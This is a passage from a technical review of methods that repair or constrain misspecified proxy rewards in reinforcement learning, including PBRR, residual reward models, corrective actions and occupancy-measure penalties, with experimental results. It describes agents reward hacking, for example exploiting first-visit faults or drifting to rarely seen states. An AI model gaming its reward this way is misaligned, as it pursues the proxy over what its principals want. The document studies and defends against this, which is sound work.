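With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every rival in at least one round of the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, but not in traffic. No rival was significantly better than PBRR in any task after the first answers. A significant lead in at least one of many rounds is a fairly easy standard to meet. More persuasively, PBRR's average was at least as high as every rival's in every round of all four tasks from the second round onwards. But this average excludes the two best and two worst seeds,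 so it could hide a method's complete failure on two of the nine seeds.

### Why two rivals fail on the tomato grid

After 1,800 answers, about five rounds, the method that learns from scratch has received many pairs in which the principal prefers the run that visits more tomatoes. A simple reward function that gives a reward whenever the robot enters a square with a tomato fits these answers, but the true reward function counts only the first visit. The agent trained on the learned function stays at one tomato and collects the reward repeatedly. More answers can correct this, but the next reward function may have a different fault, so performance goes up and down. PBRR avoids the problem because its proxy already counts only first visits.

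The residual method starts from the same proxy but fails for a different reason. Its first policy goes straight to the sprinkler. The method compares only runs of this policy, and since they all head for the sprinkler, no comparison can show that it is worthless. The runs differ mainly in how many of the three tomatoes along the way the robot visits. The principal prefers the runs with more tomatoes, so the method raises the reward for those squares. This makes the same corner of the grid even more attractive, so the next policy goes there again and the tomatoes in the upper half never appear in a comparison.

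The ensemble cannot solve this problem by choosing the most uncertain pairs, because every available pair concerns the same corner. A full posterior would have the same problem if the method drew its questions from the same runs. It would help only if the method also used the posterior's uncertainty to send the robot elsewhere.

PBRR compares a run that ends at the sprinkler with a reference run that waters three tomatoes. The principal prefers the reference run, so the correction lowers the reward at the sprinkler. The proxy's other rewards can then lead the agent to the remaining tomatoes, including those the reference policy never visits.

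Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that similar failures explain the competing methods' poor results in the other tasks, which are harder to inspect. The residual method did well on the robot tasks it was designed for. They think this is because an agent trained on those tasks' proxy rewards already made real progress towards the goal.

### Removing parts of the method

PBRR differs from the residual method in the runs it compares and in its loss. To test these differences separately, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first kept PBRR's comparisons but replaced its loss with the standard preference loss. This made returns lower and much less stable in all four tasks. On the tomato grid, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, and the agent copied that policy without exploring further.

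They then trained the two competing residual methods with PBRR's loss, but these still needed more answers than PBRR in every task except traffic. So both the choice of runs and the loss contribute to the result outside traffic.

Removing only one of the two penalties in the loss had a smaller effect. In traffic and on the tomato grid, PBRR did as well with either penalty alone as with both. In the pandemic task, removing L⁺, which discourages changes where the proxy already ranks two runs correctly, hurt performance more. In the insulin task, removing L⁻, which discourages raising the reward of a preferred run, hurt performance more.

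The insulin result is surprising because L⁻ suits proxies that give too much reward, and the insulin proxy gives too little reward to healthy but expensive treatment. A likely explanation is that lowering the reward for cheap, dangerous treatment can change the ranking just as well as raising the reward for good treatment.

Another experiment replaced half of each round's questions with comparisons between two runs of the trained policy. This worsened early performance on the tomato grid and in the pandemic task, and later performance in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, however, the mixed version eventually overtook ordinary PBRR, which is consistent with the weakness of always comparing with a fixed reference.

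### Worse proxies, reference policies and answers

PBRR's loss works best when the proxy is too generous, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested proxies they describe as pessimistic. On the tomato grid, they made the proxy penalise visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still reached nearly optimal performance but needed more answers. In the traffic benchmark, they made the proxy by removing the part of the true reward function that favours speed, and PBRR repaired it after one round.

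The third proxy that the researchers call pessimistic, for the pandemic task, is the true reward function with the penalty for critical cases reduced to a twentieth. PBRR repaired this proxy too, but it is overly optimistic by the researchers' definition, because reducing a penalty can only raise the reward. The evidence about pessimistic proxies therefore comes from the grid task, the traffic task and the original insulin task.

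PBRR did not reach nearly optimal performance on the tomato grid when the proxy was a neural network with random weights, which carries no useful information. This is unsurprising given its design, since PBRR relies on the proxy wherever comparisons show no fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch when no informative proxy is available, but they do not give a way to tell in advance whether a proxy is informative enough.

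The quality of the reference policy mattered far less. Replacing it with a randomly initialised policy left performance largely unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that for many tasks such a policy should always be available as a reference. This makes PBRR easier to use, but the theorem that the agent ends up no worse than its reference then gives only a very weak guarantee, because a random policy can be very bad.

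The test with noisier answers was narrower and used the tomato grid. The researchers divided the difference in return by a number T before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Performance did not change when they raised T from 1 to 1.1, but it got worse when they raised T to 2. At T = 2, a principal who would have chosen the better run 90% of the time chooses it only 75% of the time. People could easily be this unreliable when comparing long, complicated runs.

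### Training for longer on a repaired proxy

A repaired reward function should also work for agents other than the ones that helped to produce it. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents with different random seeds on the repaired proxies for traffic, insulin and the pandemic. The new agents performed nearly optimally. The researchers then continued training beyond the number of steps they had used during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

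To save time, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues originally trained the insulin agents for 150 iterations of 10,000 steps each, or 1.5 million steps in total. *Correlated Proxies* had used 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each, or 50 million, for the same task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked that 1.5 million steps were enough for an agent to exploit the original proxy, and that training on the true reward function still gave about the best achievable result. But PBRR can correct only the faults that its trained policies reveal, and an agent with more training may find others.

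*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports a similar pattern for uncorrected proxies. In a traffic simulation, agents with small networks merged onto the highway, and only those with larger networks learned to block the ramp. In an Atari game, longer training first raised both the proxy reward and the true reward, then lowered the true reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is practical for a fixed task, but it makes the repaired proxy valid only for that amount of training. A principal who later wants to use a larger network or a better learning algorithm would need to collect new comparisons, because the number of steps would no longer indicate how thoroughly the agent can search for faults in the proxy.

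## Residual reward models and the prior they imply

The residual method that got stuck on the tomato grid comes from robotics, where a rough reward function often points in a useful direction. *Residual Reward Models* defines the reward that trains the robot as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

Here r₀ is a fixed starting reward. The residual r′ is a neural network trained on preferences, and it plays the same role as PBRR's correction g. The network takes the state, the action and the value of r₀ as inputs.

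The starting reward can come from a person, a language model or inverse reinforcement learning. A person can write it, for instance, as the negative sum of the distances from the robot's hand to an object and from the object to its goal. To get one from a language model, the researchers gave GPT-5 a description of the task and the simulator's source code without the true reward function, asked for five candidates and kept the one that ran best. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations, usually 50.

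On a button-pressing task, a fixed reward with a residual reached a 100% success rate, while a single reward network trained on demonstrations and then adjusted with preferences stalled at 20%. The researchers found that the training signal to the single network fell almost to zero when they switched from demonstrations to preferences. A fixed starting reward avoids this switch because the residual is trained with only one kind of loss.

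### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

The method looks like a pure correction of a single reward function, but it has a Bayesian derivation. Suppose that before any answers arrive, the true reward has a Gaussian distribution with its centre at the starting reward and variance σ². Then

log P(r) = −(r − r₀)² / 2σ² + constant

The maximum a posteriori estimate is the reward function at the peak of the posterior. To find it, add the log-likelihood of the answers D to the log-prior and maximise:

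best r = argmax [log P(D | r) − (r − r₀)² / 2σ²]

Since r − r₀ is the residual, this is the same as

best r′ = argmin [L_pref + r′² / 2σ²]

where L_pref is the standard preference loss, summed over all comparisons. (One intermediate line in the paper has a plus sign before the squared term, which would favour large corrections. The line after it has the correct sign.)

A method that adds a squared penalty on its correction therefore has an implicit prior centred on the proxy. A heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller variance, meaning more confidence in the proxy. Although the principal supplies only a single reward function, whoever sets the penalty decides how much evidence it takes to overrule that function. PBRR's own penalties fit this reading only loosely, because a prior has to be fixed before the principal answers, and the runs that PBRR penalises depend on those answers.

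### Four answers against the proxy

Suppose the agent chooses once between two outcomes, A and B. The proxy gives A a reward 2 higher than B, the prior variance of this difference is 1, and every preference favours B. Let d be the true difference, A minus B. After n preferences, the best estimate minimises

n log(1 + eᵈ) + (d − 2)² / 2

The minimum is where d = 2 − n / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which gives these values:

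| Preferences for B | Best estimate of A's lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.22 |

The agent keeps choosing A through the first three answers, is indifferent after the fourth and switches to B after the fifth. Without the prior, a single answer would switch it, and the estimate would have no lower limit. In general, cancelling a proxy lead of D takes 2D/σ² unanimous answers. The two outcomes here would be level after one answer if the variance were 4, and after sixteen if it were ¼.

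(The paper writes its preference loss as an average over comparisons and leaves the penalty at full weight. Taken literally, this would keep the estimate at 1.23 however many answers favoured B. The penalty has to shrink in proportion to the number of answers for the derivation to hold.)

The estimate of 0 after four answers leaves out how uncertain it is. The curvature at the posterior's peak is 1 + 4 × ¼ = 2, so a Gaussian approximation has a variance of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.71, not much less than the initial 1. If 4,000 answers had split evenly between A and B instead, the best estimate would also be about 0, but with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Both agents have the same point estimate, but only the first has much reason to ask another question. After the fifth answer, the first agent acts as if B were better, although the same approximation still gives A about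 a 37% chance of being better.

A penalised correction keeps the peak of the posterior and discards its spread. An agent that only maximises expected return may lose little, but without the spread it cannot plan cautiously in the way that the robot in inverse reward design does.

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives a more practical example. A robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a table, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop. The table is close by, so the corrected path avoids both. A robot that keeps only its best estimate learns to avoid both, even if the person doesn't mind it crossing the table. A robot that also keeps the uncertainty around that estimate has low uncertainty about the laptop and high uncertainty about the table, so it can next start from a position where a correction would show whether the person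 wants it to avoid the table.

The standard method for such corrections adjusts the estimated weights ŵ by

ŵ ← ŵ + α[φ(corrected path) − φ(original path)]

with one learning rate α for every feature. Losey and O'Malley replace α with a matrix that depends on the current uncertainty, using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Weights that are still uncertain then change more than weights that are already well known. In simulations with 48 arrangements of the robot, laptop and table, the filter learned faster than the standard method. This held even though the simulated person's corrections were biased in a way that violated the filter's assumptions. Letting the robot choose informative arrangements helped most when it already knew one preference well and not the other.

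A residual reward model does not lose accuracy in quite this way, because it stores all its answers and refits the residual to them. The disagreement among its three residual networks also gives a rough measure of uncertainty. But the robot still trains on a single reward value for each state and action.

### A limit in place of the penalty

The experiments in *Residual Reward Models* rely on a tanh function in the network's last layer instead of the Gaussian penalty. The tanh limits each step's correction to between −1 and 1. In Bayesian terms this is roughly a flat prior, under which all corrections inside the limits are equally probable and all others are impossible.

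In the example with two outcomes, by contrast, this prior does nothing to hold a small correction near zero, so a single preference for B pushes both corrections towards their limits. But together they can never change the gap between A and B by as much as 2, so A keeps some of its lead however many people prefer B. The limit is looser over longer behaviour. In the robot tasks, which compare segments of 50 steps, the total correction to a segment can be almost 50 in either direction.

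The scale of the starting reward therefore matters a lot. To keep it comparable with the residual, the method divides the starting reward by its standard deviation if that exceeds 1. According to the paper's appendix, the rewards in the experiments were already small enough that this made no difference.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In four tasks, a robot arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, or opened or unlocked a door. Two involved walking, and the last two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images in place of exact positions. A program compared segments by their true return, making 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons in the arm tasks and 500 or 1,000 in the walking tasks.

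The main comparison was with PEBBLE, which learns its whole reward function from preferences. Residual models learned faster with all three kinds of starting reward. They also needed fewer answers. When the researchers cut the number of answers from 50 to 5 every 5,000 steps, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while residual models with a hand-written or language-model reward still succeeded at least 85% of the time.

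The starting rewards were far from sufficient on their own. Agents trained on them without a residual succeeded at most 60% of the time in the two tasks where the researchers tried this with exact positions, and almost never in the image tasks. For walking, the hand-written reward only penalised leaning over, so any reward for moving forward had to come from preferences.

On the two-legged walker, learning was slower with GPT-5's reward than with the simple hand-written one. GPT-5's reward added a score for speed to scores for posture and height, so a walker that stood still at the right height earned half the maximum. The true reward function multiplies posture by a term for speed, and standing still earns only a sixth of the maximum. The residual first had to cancel this incentive to stand still. In the arm tasks that used exact positions, however, GPT-5's rewards gave the best results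 of the three.

Most of these incomplete rewards still bring the robot close to the desired behaviour, for example by moving its hand near a button. The proxy rewards in the reward-hacking tasks of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not, and the same method did poorly on those tasks.

The researchers also transferred policies from a simulator to a physical Franka Panda arm. For each entry below, they ran 20 trials with each of five seeds and counted a trial as successful if the final position was within 5 centimetres of the target.

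| Task | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE | Residual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick-and-reach | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick-and-reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The starting reward for pushing and for pick-and-reach was only the negative of the distance between hand and cube. In the easier tasks, the starting reward mainly sped up learning, since PEBBLE eventually did almost as well. In pick-and-reach, PEBBLE never succeeded within 800,000 steps, probably because an arm that rarely touches the cube produces few comparisons about lifting it. A program generated the preferences for all three tasks in simulation, so the physical trials test whether the learned behaviour transfers, not whether the method works with human judgement.

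### Wrong answers and human answers

A prior should help most when the evidence is unreliable. The researchers tested this on the button task with two kinds of error. In one, the program sampled its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so it made mistakes mainly on close comparisons. In the other, it reversed 10% or 15% of its answers at random, including those on easy comparisons. The table gives success rates at the end of training.

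| Method | Bradley-Terry noise | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Residual, hand-written start | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Residual, language-model start | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Residual, demonstration start | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Trained on the true reward | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

(The first column uses PEBBLE as the preference-only method and the other two use a different one, with longer training, so only comparisons within a column are safe.)

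The starting reward protects against some errors, but this protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15% halved the success rate of the best version. Reversed answers are especially harmful because the Bradley-Terry model treats a mistake on an easy comparison as almost impossible, so fitting that answer changes the reward a lot. The paper's loss makes no allowance for random answers, such as the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Adding one might help more than a better starting reward would, but the researchers did not test this.

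Five volunteers compared pairs of short animations of an arm opening a window. The limit was 400 answers, collected in batches of 20 during the first 200,000 steps. The residual model used the distance from hand to object as its starting reward. It learned faster than PEBBLE and reached a higher success rate.

This is a small study of one task, and the volunteers had unusual help because the interface displayed each segment's true return above the animation. The researchers intended the number as a guide for doubtful cases, but they report that in comparisons of the kind they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. So the volunteers did not simply copy the number, but the function used to measure success was also not quite what they wanted.

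### Starting rewards that point the wrong way

The most surprising experiment reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that the robot received more reward for staying away from the button. An agent trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but the residual model still reached a 100% success rate.

The residual model could correct a reversed starting reward because its residual network receives that reward as an input, and a reversed reward still measures the right quantity, only with the wrong sign. The network learned that low values of this input went with preferred behaviour, and within 50,000 steps the learned reward agreed with almost all the true preferences.

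The residual must stay between −1 and 1, so this is possible only if the starting reward has a small range. Suppose the original reward p ranges from −1 to 0. The reversed reward is −p, and adding a residual of 2p + 1, which is within the limits, gives p + 1. This ranks all behaviour of equal length exactly as p does. If the reversed reward varied by more than 2, no residual within the limits could restore the order of its best and worst states.

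The recovery also takes time. On the door-unlocking task, the residual model with a reversed reward learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no starting reward. Random starting rewards did little harm on the button task, perhaps because the network can learn to subtract a number that it receives as an input. With a starting reward of zero, the method at first lagged behind PEBBLE because it omits the exploration phase that PEBBLE runs before its first query.

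Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, also try to improve the starting reward. They have a language model write several reward functions in code, then keep the one that agrees with the most preferences, and they repeat this during training. Choosing by task success instead can favour a reward that lets a robot in a hammering task strike the nail with the hammer's handle. A residual learned from images then adds what the code misses. The combination outperformed existing methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks.

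In *CoRe*, a vision-language model instead of a person supplies the preferences by comparing videos. The residual therefore moves the reward towards that model's preferences, which may differ from the principal's. The derivation of the Gaussian prior also no longer applies directly, because the same preferences help to choose the centre of the prior and are then used again as evidence. A posterior computed this way would be too narrow.

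### Corrective actions

Evidence other than preferences can also correct a proxy. A person who watches a car brake too late may find it easier to point to the moment when it should have changed lanes than to compare two whole drives. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, combine a proxy with such corrections. Their method, ICoPro, shows a person short segments of the agent's behaviour, 10 steps long in a driving task and 25 in Atari games. The person can pick one step and name a better action, or leave the segment uncorrected.

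ICoPro does not learn a correction term for the reward function. It changes the agent's Q-function, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each corrected state, it minimises a margin loss:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the person's action. The margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.05 for every other action, so the loss reaches zero only when the person's action has a value at least 0.05 higher than any alternative.

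Each round first trains the agent on the corrections alone, then on the proxy with ordinary reinforcement learning while keeping the margin loss. The second phase spreads the effect of a correction to earlier states, because a state becomes more valuable if a good action is available later. In states without a correction, the method treats the action a recent copy of the agent would choose as if a person had recommended it. These substitutes get the same overall weight as the real corrections. They reduce the number of labels needed and keep the policy from changing abruptly.

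The method produces a corrected policy but no repaired reward function for training a different agent. It also has no explicit model of how reliable the person is. It relies on the hope that the proxy and the person make mistakes in different situations, and Jiang and colleagues leave the question of when this holds to future work.

The ICoPro experiments used Atari games, with a program instead of a person labelling at most 1% of the steps. With the larger of two label budgets, ICoPro scored higher than training on the proxy alone in all seven of the harder games. In six of those games it also beat two methods that learn only from corrections, and in the seventh it tied with one of the two. In Boxing it scored 61.5, against 2.0 for the proxy alone and 25.0 for the better of the two correction-only methods. With the smaller label budget, it did worse than the proxy alone in one game, Hero.

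These results are weaker evidence about misspecified rewards than they seem. The corrections came from another agent trained on the same proxy for longer. In Boxing, for example, it trained for 10 million steps, while ICoPro trained for 500,000. The corrections therefore mostly helped ICoPro learn sooner what more training on the proxy would have taught it.

The driving task is a better test, because the simulated labeller had learned from a different reward function than the agent's proxies. ICoPro came close to the labeller's behaviour with each of four proxies, including one that penalised only crashes. It also performed well when up to a quarter of the corrections were random.

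The most relevant evidence comes from a small study with human labels, fewer than 500 per task. In the submarine game Seaquest, the proxy never properly rewards rescuing divers. Jiang and colleagues report that the agent trained with human corrections rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, against 1.9 for the program that had served as labeller and 2.1 for an agent that only imitated the human corrections. In the driving task, where people were told to go as fast as possible without crashing, ICoPro crashed in 22% of runs and pure imitation of the same labels in 41%. Using the proxy alongside the human labels made the driving considerably safer, but the crash rate was still far from what those people asked for.

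## Keeping the proxy and limiting how far it is optimised

Unlike the correction methods described so far, the method in *Correlated Proxies* does not need people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the proxy unchanged and subtract a penalty when the agent departs from a reference policy. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward function correlate in the situations the reference policy produces, as mean speed and short commutes do in ordinary traffic.

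### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J(π) > J(π′)

Here J is the true expected return and J_proxy is the expected return on the proxy. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

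In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward function, while the second scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward function.

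Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward function does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same return. They accept that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, since it counts good behaviour that an agent would never come across while optimising the proxy. They conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation.

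Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy to make the definition less strict. They count a reward function as a proxy only if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the reference policy visits. This excludes functions that nobody would reasonably choose, such as the negative of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

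### A penalty on rare behaviour

Suppose an agent makes one choice among three outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1% | −1 | 2 |

The two reward functions agree on 99% of what the reference policy does, and their correlation is about 0.83. Yet an agent that maximises the proxy always chooses C and earns −1, while the reference policy earns 0.485. This is reward hacking under both definitions. If the true reward for C were 0.6, the pair would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because A would be better than C, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because always choosing C would beat the reference policy.

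To measure how far a policy departs from the reference, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. In the example it is simply the chance of each outcome. The chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures is

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

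Dividing by μ_ref makes the divergence large when a policy often does what the reference policy rarely does. The divergence is 99 for a policy that always chooses C and about 1 for one that always chooses A.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on true improvement:

(J(π) − J(π_ref)) / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π_ref)) / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Here σ and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and J is an average per step. The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy is then ρ times the rescaled true reward plus an error with variance 1 − ρ². The error averages zero under the reference policy, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality another policy can raise this average to at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any gain in the rescaled proxy beyond that must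 come from the true reward.

The agent therefore maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − ρ²)

In the example, λ is about 0.29. Always choosing A scores 0.71, the reference policy scores 0.52, and always choosing C scores −0.84, so the penalty puts them in the right order. The theorem guarantees that always choosing A improves the true return by at least 0.24, and the actual improvement is 0.515.

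The penalty reduces exploitation of the proxy but does not eliminate it. The policy with the highest penalised score chooses A 94.4% of the time and C 5.6% of the time, over five times as often as the reference policy. Its true return is 0.89, which is much higher than the reference policy's but lower than the return from always choosing A.

Copying the reference policy incurs no penalty, so an agent that optimises this objective perfectly never does worse than the reference, but it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy beats the reference on both reward functions, but the bound is not positive for any policy. A designer who doesn't know ρ can't simply choose the most cautious penalty, λ = σ_proxy, because it is always at least as large as the gain in proxy reward and so gives the agent no reason to leave the reference policy.

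### Occupancy or action probabilities

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's action probabilities and the original model's. This penalty is easier to compute, but small changes in action probabilities can have large effects over time. In the insulin task, an agent can stay close to the reference while giving slightly less insulin at each dose, but the patient's glucose still ends up far outside the healthy range.

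The theoretical argument uses a similar case, in which a policy in a good state has a 1% chance at each step of taking an action that leads permanently to a bad state. Raising this chance to 2% hardly changes the action probabilities, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it reduces the time spent in the good state by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but has a lower true return. This does not mean that such penalties usually fail. When a language model gives a single response to a prompt and the whole response counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

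The choice of divergence also matters, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how unusual an action is. If the reference policy chose C once in a million times, a policy that always chose C would have a KL divergence of about 14 from it, while √χ² would be about 1,000.

### Results in five tasks

Occupancy measures are hard to compute in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's steps from those of the reference policy. Its output estimates the ratio μ/μ_ref, and the agent trains on

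proxy(s, a) − (λ/√χ²) · μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a)

This has the same form as a proxy plus a correction term, but the term contains no information about what the principal wants. It depends only on how unusual a step is, and it changes whenever the policy does.

They tested the method on versions of the four tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used, and on a language model. For the language model, the proxy was a small reward model, and a much larger one stood in for the true reward function. The table gives median true returns over five seeds.

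| Task | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

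The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every task. It also closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about 11% in the pandemic task. The best pandemic policy probably differs a lot from what governments did, so the penalty discourages the agent from finding it.

The language model improved only slightly. A judge model preferred its responses to the original model's 52.8% of the time with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty. The χ² penalty was more reliable. Its win rates stayed between 52% and 54% across seeds, while one of the five runs with the KL penalty fell to 12%.

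These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the best true return. A principal who cannot measure the true return cannot choose the strength this way. In the traffic environment, a quarter of the best strength gave a true return of −54,350, nearly as bad as no penalty. Five times the best strength gave −1,850, which still beat the reference policy, so making the penalty too strong was much safer than making it too weak.

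### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the same assumption but choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy.

In the example with three outcomes, only two reward functions have the right correlation with the proxy once we fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. Fixing these does not affect which policy is best. One is the true reward function, which gives 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The other gives about 0.78 for A, 0.11 for B and 4.45 for C. The evidence cannot distinguish them because they differ greatly only on C, which the reference policy rarely produces.

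A robust agent chooses A about 96% of the time and C about 4%, which earns 0.92 whichever function is right. An agent that gave the two functions equal probability and maximised the average reward would always choose C, which averages 1.72. The robust agent avoids always choosing C, and it does so without assigning any probabilities. Because it is cautious, however, it would earn 0.92 if the second function were right, when it could have earned 4.45.

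The approach therefore falls between the two families. Like a Bayesian method, it considers many reward functions, but it has no prior and cannot treat one candidate as more plausible than another. Risk-averse planning under a posterior is also cautious, but it can ignore candidates that are very unlikely given the evidence.

In larger problems the set is infinite, but Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst case. With both rewards rescaled as before, the agent maximises

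ρ · J_proxy(π) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − J_proxy(π)²)

This resembles the earlier objective, except that the penalty no longer covers the part of the departure that follows the proxy. It is the exact worst case, so no better guarantee is possible from the same assumption. In the example, the guaranteed improvement for always choosing A rises from 0.24 to 0.29.

The next table compares the two methods. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations of reward, with the reference policy at zero, and true returns are in each task's own units.

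| Task | Assumed ρ | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Worst case: robust | True return: reference | True return: occupancy penalty | True return: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
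| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The robust method has a better worst case than the occupancy penalty in every task, but a better true return only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. In the pandemic task, the policy trained with the occupancy penalty had a lower true return than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition.

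However, all the worst-case returns are negative, whereas a policy that copied the reference would score zero. Training therefore did not find the best policy for the robust objective, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies beats the reference. Their true returns are good because the true reward function is much more favourable to them than the worst one in the set.

Some of the difference between the methods comes from estimating occupancy more accurately. The correlation places no limit on the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so even rare visits there can be arbitrarily harmful. In traffic, the policy trained with the occupancy penalty spent about 0.04% of its time in such places. Training the discriminator more thoroughly halved that share and improved the worst case to −13,500 without changing the objective.

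Liu and colleagues also describe a version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It considers fewer reward functions and shows which weights would make the policy perform worst, so a designer can see where the proxy is weak. In the pandemic task, it raised the true return to −9.90. Its worst-case performance declined when the true reward used a feature missing from training.

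### Choosing the correlation and the reference policy

Both methods need a value for ρ, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody can observe. For a learned proxy, test data can help estimate ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 0.9. For a hand-written proxy, people would have to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

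Such a sample can easily miss the rare cases that matter. In the three-outcome example, 100 draws from the reference policy contain no C 37% of the time. The two reward functions then match perfectly on those draws, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the coefficient λ is zero.

Liu and colleagues chose ρ by trying several values and comparing worst-case returns, which does not require the true reward function. But the results depended heavily on ρ. On the tomato grid, the robust agent beat the reference policy's score of 5.96 for every value from 0.2 to 0.6, but scored only 0.13 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.7. In traffic, of the values from 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better true return than the reference policy.

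The theory predicts failure at high values of ρ, where the agent relies too heavily on the proxy. Failure at ρ = 0.1 is more worrying, because a low value should keep the agent close to the reference policy. The likely cause is error in training or in estimating occupancy, so choosing a low ρ is not a reliable safeguard in practice.

The reference policy must be good enough to be worth staying near and varied enough to include some behaviour that would improve on it. On the tomato grid, Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs by training on the true reward function and adding 10% random actions, which a real principal could not do. With the weaker reference policies that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, PBRR clearly outperformed these penalties in three of the four tasks.

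### Strong optimisation of a fixed proxy

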